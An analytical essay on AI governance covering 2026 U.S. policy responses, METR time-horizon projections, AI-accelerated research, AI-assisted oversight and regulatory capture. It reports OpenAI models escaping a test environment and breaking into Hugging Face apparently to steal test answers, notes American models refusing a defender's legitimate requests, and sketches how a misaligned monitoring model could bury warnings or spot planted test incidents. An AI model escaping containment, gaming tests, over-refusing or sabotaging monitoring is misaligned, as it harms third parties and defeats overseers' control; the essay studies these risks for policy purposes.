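*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the possibility that the planner will not be human. If transformative AI acquires fixed values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger and never take the precautions.

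Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that people who care about survival should often welcome faster technological progress, since it shortens the dangerous period. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) more cautiously find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. Both findings concern progress in all technologies together, so they don't rule out slowing the most dangerous AI while medicine, cybersecurity and safety research carry on. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly leave room for well-targeted restrictions.

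### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Two events in 2026 tested the first steps of the chain before transformative AI had arrived. The first began when Anthropic discovered in internal tests that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in widely used software far faster than people or existing tools. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of companies, including its rivals Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first.

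On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced this, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of five of America's largest banks in person. It helped that Anthropic had already briefed senior officials privately and that many of the bankers happened to be in Washington for another meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The warning meeting would not have happened if Anthropic had kept its finding to itself.

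Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* observes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The bankers received a serious warning but no indication of what the law now required of them. The article proposes that regulators set out in advance when they will call such a meeting and who must attend, and that they send a confidential written summary afterwards. Regulators may prefer not to keep a record, because lawyers can obtain it and it limits what officials can do next time. But without one, the next officials to face such a model will have less to learn from.

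Eight weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. One of the few changes shortened the time the government would have with a new model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30.

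*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gives several agencies new work. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with willing companies to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

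Everything the order offers developers is voluntary, and it explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The measurements also cover only cyber abilities. They would help show how much damage a misaligned model could do, but not whether a model was misaligned.

The White House roughly met its own deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August, two months after the order, that the arrangements for reviewing models were complete. But Forlini (2026) reported the next day that the White House planned to show the details only to a select group of companies. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, describes a framework that leaves out open-source models and encourages companies to share their other covered models as close to public release as possible. When a review starts so late, officials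 have little time to design new tests, and companies have little time before launch to fix any problems officials find.

In one case the government went well beyond voluntary review. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration suspended two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that it could hold back a frontier model without a new AI law. But others could not tell how it had decided. In August a group of senators complained of a "black-box" process in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They warned that customers who fear losing access to American models without notice may switch to Chinese ones, which American officials are much less able to oversee.

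### The response to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, apparently to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years, but people often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

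Fears about AI models breaking containment were harder to dismiss after the OpenAI hack into Hugging Face. Members of Congress were calling for regulation the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). The White House was more restrained. An official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill.

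Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could move so quickly because they had published a draft in June, before the incident drew attention to the bill. A month after the introduction, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for additional language on keeping models contained. The Future of Privacy Forum had found a gap in the June draft. Its definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, although the state laws cover such cases. By early December the House still had not voted on the bill.

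Congress had more trouble finding out what had happened. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and noted that the company did not seem to have detected or stopped the activity as it happened. In a separate letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked the company to publish its logs and answer questions by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and without the logs. Casar called the reply "insufficient", although it revealed serious security mistakes, including a badly built test environment.

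The reply also cited assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks. METR published its investigation on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. An outside group can learn a good deal from an incident quickly, but the company can decide how much to show it. A letter from a member of Congress cannot force a company to hand over records, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Democrats will chair the House committees from January 2027.

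The incident became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the models had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might have heard about it much later or never. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the American ones refused too many of its requests. People writing rules about safeguards can learn from this case, in which safeguards against attackers hindered a defender.

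The incident is some evidence for the hopeful view, because it suggests that AI systems may defy their developers openly while the damage can still be repaired. If misaligned models usually did this, governments would get many warnings. But the models at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and did little to hide, so overseers can learn little from them about a model that would wait for a better opportunity.

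### Lasting capacity or voluntary promises

In September, Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments under President Biden, including to share details of their models with the government. In the three years since, models had become far more capable and a real escape had occurred, but the White House still asked for voluntary commitments. It also commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers.

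The United States gained some lasting capacity in 2026, nearly all of it in cybersecurity. The National Security Agency gets regular practice from measuring each new model's cyber abilities, and it has technical staff that CAISSI lacks. If the clearinghouse works, software will remain safer whoever is in office. But these gains rest on an executive order, which the next president could revoke in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's. CAISSI got no more money, and no new federal statute gives anyone the right to inspect a model or investigate an accident.

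Eight months is a short time for legislation, so the absence of a statute by December is weak evidence that Congress will never pass one. It is stronger evidence that Congress moves more slowly than the executive branch, which responded to Mythos within a day and had a review process within four months. If transformative AI arrives as abruptly, Washington's early response will probably consist of meetings, executive orders and voluntary agreements. Britain could promise its testing institute more money within months because a British government can usually count on Parliament to approve its spending, whereas an American president needs Congress to fund a larger CAISI.

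## Whether oversight can keep up with AI-driven development

Everything that could improve oversight after transformative AI arrives takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. If AI also does a growing share of AI research, an oversight body could fall further behind even if it improves every year.

### How far AI moves during a delay

METR, one of the non-profits that investigated the OpenAI incident, tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so much faster than a person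 would.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If L is the length of a delay and T is the doubling time, the horizon grows during the delay by this factor:

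growth = 2^(L/T)

The table applies the formula to several delays. It also shows the results for a doubling time of seven months, which is at the slow end of METR's earlier estimate of the long-run trend.

| Delay | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months | What a 27-hour horizon becomes at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, California's usual limit for reporting an incident | 1.1 | 1.05 | 30 hours |
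| 180 days, the FRONTIER Act's deadline for new rules | 3 | 1.8 | About two working weeks |
| Two years | 100 | 11 | 1.4 working years |
| Three years | 1,000 | 35 | 14 working years |
| 63 months, the EU AI Act from proposal to enforcement | 185,000 | 512 | 2,500 working years |

An incident report arrives before the models have changed much, but a rule that takes three years to make might apply to models that can complete in one go a task that would take a person a third of a career.

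### Why the calculation is rough

The formula shouldn't be extrapolated very far. The bottom row of the table, for example, refers to tasks that would take a person 2,500 years, and no such task exists to test a model on. Even over three years, small errors in the doubling time matter a great deal. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a 10% error in either direction would put the three-year factor anywhere from about 550 to 2,200.

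The doubling time may not stay constant either. The horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years if it did, about 1,400-fold if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and about 40-fold if each took 10% more. METR (2026) warned in January that changing a similar assumption in one well-known forecast moves its date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

Doubling the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

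Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. Real research also seems to be harder than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI and Google's published figures on their own work. The estimates imply that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the equivalent was about 12 minutes. The two figures differ partly because they describe different models, but when Naam compared figures for comparable models, the benchmark-based estimate was still 33 times too long.

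Most importantly, time horizon does not measure danger. A model that can do a 14-year task is not a thousand times as dangerous as one that can do a 27-hour task. The danger depends on the model's goals, its access and how well its safeguards work. Risk might jump within a single doubling of the time horizon, when a model first becomes able to copy itself to outside computers and stay hidden. It might also barely change over several doublings that only make the model a better programmer.

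Longer horizons do make oversight more work, however, because someone has to time people doing the tasks. Timing three experts on each of 200 tasks that take 27 hours would take about eight working years. If the horizon tripled in 180 days, a new test with the same number of experts and tasks, each three times as long, would take about 25 working years. METR already lacks human timings for most of its longer tasks.

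### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In the year to October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, and AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at that pace. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

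Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. A company improves its models by using more computing power and by finding better methods. To double overall progress through methods alone, it has to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about twelve.

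Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed information. No American testing body has the power to demand the missing evidence, so officials who want to know how fast AI is speeding up its own development must either trust METR's judgement or persuade Anthropic to show them the evidence.

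OpenAI's figures are more mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably rise by less than those gains. Two months later, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the speed-up in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

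Whether oversight could ever catch up depends on how fast AI progresses once it can do all the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to reach that point sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Overseers would then face a very fast period followed by a slower one in which they could catch up. If progress kept accelerating, they could catch up only if AI development were deliberately slowed.

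### Why some rules age faster than others

Rules about specific abilities go out of date fastest. If a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that passes a particular hacking test, every new model may pass it by the time the rule takes effect, and the rule will no longer pick out the dangerous ones. The state laws' computing threshold instead misses more of the dangerous models over time.

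Rules about a company's conduct last longer. A duty to test each model before release, keep records, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days makes as much sense for a model with a 14-year horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon. The regulator can also enforce much of this duty without understanding the model as well as its developer does. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), legal scholar Nicholas Caputo describes how American courts handle a similar problem. Judges often cannot tell whether an agency reached the right technical conclusion, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons.

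Conduct rules still become outdated. A company can file every report on time while running tests that no longer detect anything. A requirement that staff review each change to a model achieves less once AI agents make thousands of changes a day and staff only have time to glance at them.

### A century of progress in a decade

The objection extends beyond AI models, because AI could also speed up the invention of weapons, medicines and surveillance tools, and governments would have to handle them all at once. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

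MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the amount of research the world does. They estimate that computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. At first this hardly affects total research, because AI does little of it. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

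New ideas get harder to find, and adding researchers to a problem brings diminishing returns. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that for a century of progress to happen in a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that time. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

Much research also needs laboratories, factories and patients, which AI cannot multiply so easily. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger. But nobody has seen an economy in which thinking is abundant while experiments remain scarce, so the allowance is a guess. Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science might advance quickly while drug trials took nearly as long as they do now.

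To show what this would be like for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think ten times as fast. At that pace, the 63 months between the EU AI Act's proposal and its enforcement would bring as much technological change as about 52 ordinary years.

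### Which problems can wait for AI help

If AI can do so much research, governments might do better to leave hard problems until AI can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand is of little use if AI will soon do it far better. They identify several kinds of problem that cannot wait:

- Some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the more capable AI that came later.
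- Some work takes a fixed amount of time. Countries need years to negotiate a treaty, officials serve terms of several years, and people who will make important decisions need time to learn the background.
- Some decisions set precedents. Rules on autonomous weapons written now may still apply when countries can build far larger drone armies.
- Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win. Two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner has no reason to share afterwards.

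Governments can leave some technical oversight work until later, because AI may soon write better test questions than today's evaluators, and questions written now will go out of date anyway. They have less reason to postpone giving an agency the legal right to inspect models, or reaching an understanding with rival countries, because AI cannot consent on behalf of a legislature or a foreign government.

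When Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that their argument assumes people can align superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. Moorhouse replied that other preparation is worthwhile even for somebody who thinks an AI takeover is likely. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value work on other problems about 0.4 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%, because those problems matter only if people stay in control. This is a fair defence of working on several problems, but it doesn't help a government that plans to leave misalignment to AI, because that government would need aligned AI before it could use AI to solve alignment.

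### Where AI can shorten regulatory lag

Overseers can also use AI, and some stages of lawmaking consist largely of reading and writing. AI can search incident reports for patterns, estimate a rule's costs, compare drafts and monitor whether companies comply. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a recent change to the American limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years. To change one number, the agency had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page explanation. AI could sort that many comments in days and help judges and members of Congress examine the agency's reasoning.

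But AI cannot make people agree, bring forward an election or decide a case for a judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule takes 36 months, half for analysis and drafting and half for consultation, votes and lawsuits. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the rule would still take about 20 months. Even if those steps took no time, it would take 18.

Cutting a delay from 36 months to 20 helps more than it seems. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about 1,000-fold in 36 months but only about 45-fold in 20. An agency that cannot work at the speed of AI can therefore still greatly reduce the problem by removing a year or more of delay.

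The same tools will help people who oppose a rule. A company can use AI to write longer objections and prepare more lawsuits, and a campaign can send a million different comments at almost no cost. If the agency has to answer them all, AI may save it less time than it does in the example.

### How much AI governments use

Fifty-six American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) instead counts 2,133 uses in 2024, which would make the increase 69%. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both new uses and better reporting, along with an unusually large jump at NASA.

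US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, and about half of them, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The reported uses include summarising documents, predicting outcomes and running chatbots. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of adoption vary widely between agencies.

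These counts of projects don't measure whether government works any faster. The results that governments have measured are mixed. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade then examined its own trial more closely and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Staff using Copilot wrote summaries faster than colleagues without it, but they analysed data more slowly and less accurately.

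A worse failure occurred in the United States in 2025, when the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit used an AI tool to choose which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The models in these cases were far weaker than today's, so similar trials would probably go better now. But a better model would not fix one cause of the contract tool's errors, which was that its designer gave it only the beginning of each document.

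Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that if government agencies fall far behind companies in adopting AI, they may be unable to respond to its most serious dangers. But if they hurry, they may install systems that are unsafe or that outsiders can exploit. Forethought is especially worried that agencies will hold back for years and then rush to adopt advanced AI after a crisis. It recommends improving security, procurement and technical expertise now, and preparing teams of experts who could join the government at short notice.

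Steady adoption also gives officials time to learn where AI makes mistakes. An agency that has used AI to sort incident reports for three years will know which kinds of report it tends to miss, rather than having to find out during an emergency.

### Delegating decisions to AI

Using AI to summarise comments leaves officials in charge. If AI development becomes too fast for people to follow, governments may also want AI to make some decisions itself. Caputo compares this to the way Congress delegates decisions to expert agencies. Agencies and AI systems both know more than the people who delegate to them, and both may drift from the purpose they were given.

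American administrative law deals with this in several ways that Caputo thinks could work for AI. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow, and must say so explicitly if it wants the agency to decide a matter of great importance. The agency must explain its decisions and consider public comments. Similarly, an AI system might propose the capability level at which a company must do a full safety evaluation, and an accountable official would decide whether to accept the proposal. People would keep much closer control of the most serious questions, such as how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

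Caputo's later article adds rules for agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to hold a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. The rule on updates would matter a lot if suppliers released new models every few months, because a new version could start approving applications that the old one would have rejected, even though no official had decided on a change. But if every important update required months of consultation, agencies would either be stuck with old models or lose much of the time that AI had saved them.

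The comparison with agencies has limits. An agency employs thousands of people with different motives, and some of them will object or go to the press if it does something wrong. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions may have the same flaw in every one. Fear of losing their jobs or going to prison also deters officials, and nobody knows whether any penalty would similarly deter an AI.

### The order in which abilities arrive

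Whether AI helps overseers in time depends partly on which abilities it gains first. In a post announcing an article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob argues that earlier AI systems may change the world before advanced AI arrives, for example by creating enormous political will to act or by leaving governments unable to cope. Vaintrob therefore considers predicting which changes come first at least as important as predicting when advanced AI arrives. In Vaintrob's view, people often prepare for advanced AI as though the world will still be much like today's.

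If AI becomes good at forecasting, checking arguments and helping rivals negotiate before it can automate AI research, governments will have better advice when the fastest period of AI development begins. If it automates AI research first, they will have to get through much of that period with the institutions they already have. Developers and governments can influence the order by investing more in tools for forecasting and negotiation.

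So far, AI has gained abilities in an order that mostly favours developers. It has improved fastest at programming and mathematics, which are central to building better models, and more slowly at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task testing bodies need help with, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether a company's safety case is sound is probably more like those tasks than like writing code.

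One of OpenAI's results is more encouraging for oversight. Its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, according to Udinmwen, much better than they did at complex programming. Similar agents might help an inspector notice that a training run had gone wrong, if the company let the inspector see the records. Strong programming skills also help defenders find security flaws before a misaligned model can use them.

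### Relying on AI that may be misaligned

A government that uses AI to monitor AI needs to trust at least one model. If that model is misaligned, it could mislead officials without telling an obvious lie. Suppose it ranks 10,000 incident reports by urgency and officials have time to read the top 200. The model could hide a report warning about it by ranking that report 5,000th, and the 200 that officials read would still look plausible.

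Adding monitors helps only if they fail in different ways. Two monitors that each miss 10% of incidents will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same incidents and together still miss close to 10%. Models from different companies are safer than copies, but they learn from much of the same text and by similar methods, so their failures may still overlap.

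Requiring explanations, as administrative law does, gives only partial protection. A model may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo suggests that researchers may eventually be able to inspect a model's inner workings and verify its reasons better than anyone can verify an official's. Until they can, an explanation from a model that might be misaligned is weak evidence that its decision was sound.

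Officials can rely on AI more safely when they can check its answers themselves. If AI finds a security flaw or a contradiction between two of a company's reports, a person can confirm it quickly, even if they don't trust the AI. This makes AI much more useful for finding problems than for certifying that none exist. Officials can also slip known incidents into the reports to see whether the AI flags them, although a capable model might recognise the planted incidents and flag only those.

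Another option is to monitor new models with an older one, which has a longer record and is less able to deceive anyone. But if development speeds up, the older model will understand less and less of what the newest ones do. An overseer would then have to choose between a trusted monitor that misses a great deal and a newer one that could see the danger but might have reasons to hide it.

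## How later regulators could be captured

An oversight body could gain good staff, enough money and trustworthy AI tools, yet protect the public less well than when it was new, because it had come to serve the companies it regulates. People who expect this think time helps the industry more than it helps the agency.

### Why an older agency might serve the public worse

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He describes American regulatory commissions as passing through four stages. In gestation, which can take decades, reformers campaign against an abuse until Congress passes a law. In youth, the commission is aggressive but inexperienced, and the reformers drift away because they think they have won. In maturity, it avoids conflict and hears from almost no one except the companies it regulates.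 In old age, it mainly protects those companies, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares, fits most of this pattern. For 40 years it let no new airline join the major carriers. But in the late 1970s its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped open the market, and the board closed at the end of 1984. This shows that an old agency can act against the wishes of the industry it regulates.

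In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit from the start, because the state can give them subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold prices up. Companies win because they care more than anyone else. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company will spend millions to stop the rule, and hardly anyone will take the time to defend it for $20.

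If Stigler is right, an industry can capture an agency on its first day, but industries don't always keep what they win. *Regulatory capture and the dynamics of interventionism*, a study of power companies in Quebec and Ontario up to 1944, treats capture as only a starting point, because rules designed to help an industry can have unintended effects.

### Martimort's model of favours

Martimort (1999) turned Bernstein's idea into a mathematical model in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*. In the model, capture grows out of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. A legislature relies on the agency to find out what it cannot see itself, such as a company's true costs. The company profits if officials withhold what they find, and can reward them with favours. No court would enforce this bargain, so each side keeps to it only if it expects to gain more from future dealings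 than from cheating now.

A simplified version, not Martimort's own, shows why time matters. Officials hide a bad finding each year, which saves the company R, and the company then repays them with a favour worth f. Let δ be the chance, each year, that the two will still be dealing with each other the next year. If the company cheats, it keeps f once but loses R − f in every later year, so it keeps its promise only if:

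f ≤ δ(R − f) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to f ≤ δR

Suppose R is $1 million and officials want the equivalent of $700,000 for taking the risk. If the agency has an even chance of closing within the year, the company can credibly promise at most $500,000, so no bargain is possible. Once the agency is secure and δ is 0.95, the company can credibly promise up to $950,000, which is enough for a bargain. Each side also learns over the years whether the other keeps its word.

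The legislature in Martimort's model anticipates capture and gives the agency less discretion over time, because officials who cannot change an outcome have no favours to sell. The agency comes to apply fixed rules and makes little use of what it learns, so it serves the public worse over time even if nobody ever corrupts it. This remedy would have a serious drawback for AI, because fixed rules about AI go out of date quickly.

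The model shows what follows from its assumptions but doesn't measure how often capture happens. A real legislature may not notice the danger, or may want the same things as the company.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies can also influence an agency indirectly, by spending money to sway the legislature that sets its powers and budget. In the United States, much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

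Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

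| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries, March | Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each | All three of its candidates won |
| Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, June | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act; Public First spent about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
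| South Carolina Senate race, November | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |

After the March primaries, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) expected Congress to gain three new members friendly to OpenAI, since all three seats were safely Republican. According to Fortune (2026), the safety camp had outspent its opponents by late June, nearly $28 million to $22 million, but neither side had achieved much across 35 elections. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

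A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (2026), the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC spread money over candidates who were going to win anyway. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The day after the election, White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reported that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by then.

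Money could not simply buy a Congress in 2026, but it can influence legislators without winning elections. White thinks that the crypto committees owe much of their power to legislators' fear of them, and election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming a target. Donations to safe candidates also earn gratitude. And voters were paying attention in 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped to decide key races. Stigler's reasoning suggests that companies will do better on questions few voters follow, such as what counts as an adequate safety test. Some of the industry's advertisements in Texas did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

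AI companies also lobby against one another. Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on who should be held responsible for an AI catastrophe. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes another split, over a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators every four months. It is harder for regulators to favor an industry whose companies want different things, and rivals point out the weaknesses in each company's arguments to officials. These divisions may not protect the public when all the companies want the same thing.

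### Job moves

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows why a company might prefer hiring lenient officials to bribing them. A bribe is secret, but when a lenient official moves to a well-paid job, everyone at the agency can see that the company rewards leniency.

The evidence from real agencies is less gloomy. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had, on the whole, pursued tougher cases while in government. Lawyers who want good private jobs have a reason to show their skill by winning hard cases.

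AI testing bodies are vulnerable to this kind of capture because companies pay much more than governments and both want the same few specialists. Banning officials from later industry jobs would make recruitment even harder, because a researcher who could never return to a company might not join the government. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a total ban is usually less efficient than making permission to move depend on what the official reported about the company. For example, a tester who had reported serious faults in a model could join its developer, while one who had passed it would have to wait.

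### Reliance on the company's own information

The record of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is among the best evidence that oversight improves with age, but it also shows how an old agency can come to depend on a company's word. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do checks on its behalf, and it expanded the practice in 2005, when it was 47 years old. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

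Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pointing too steeply upward. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what pilots must be taught. The pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying.

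Deception of the regulator explains part of this case, but other parts look more like capture. A 2020 House committee inquiry described occasions when FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Banking shows what happens when a company's information sets its own obligations. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, and large banks could use their own models to estimate the risk:

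required capital = 8% × loans × risk weight

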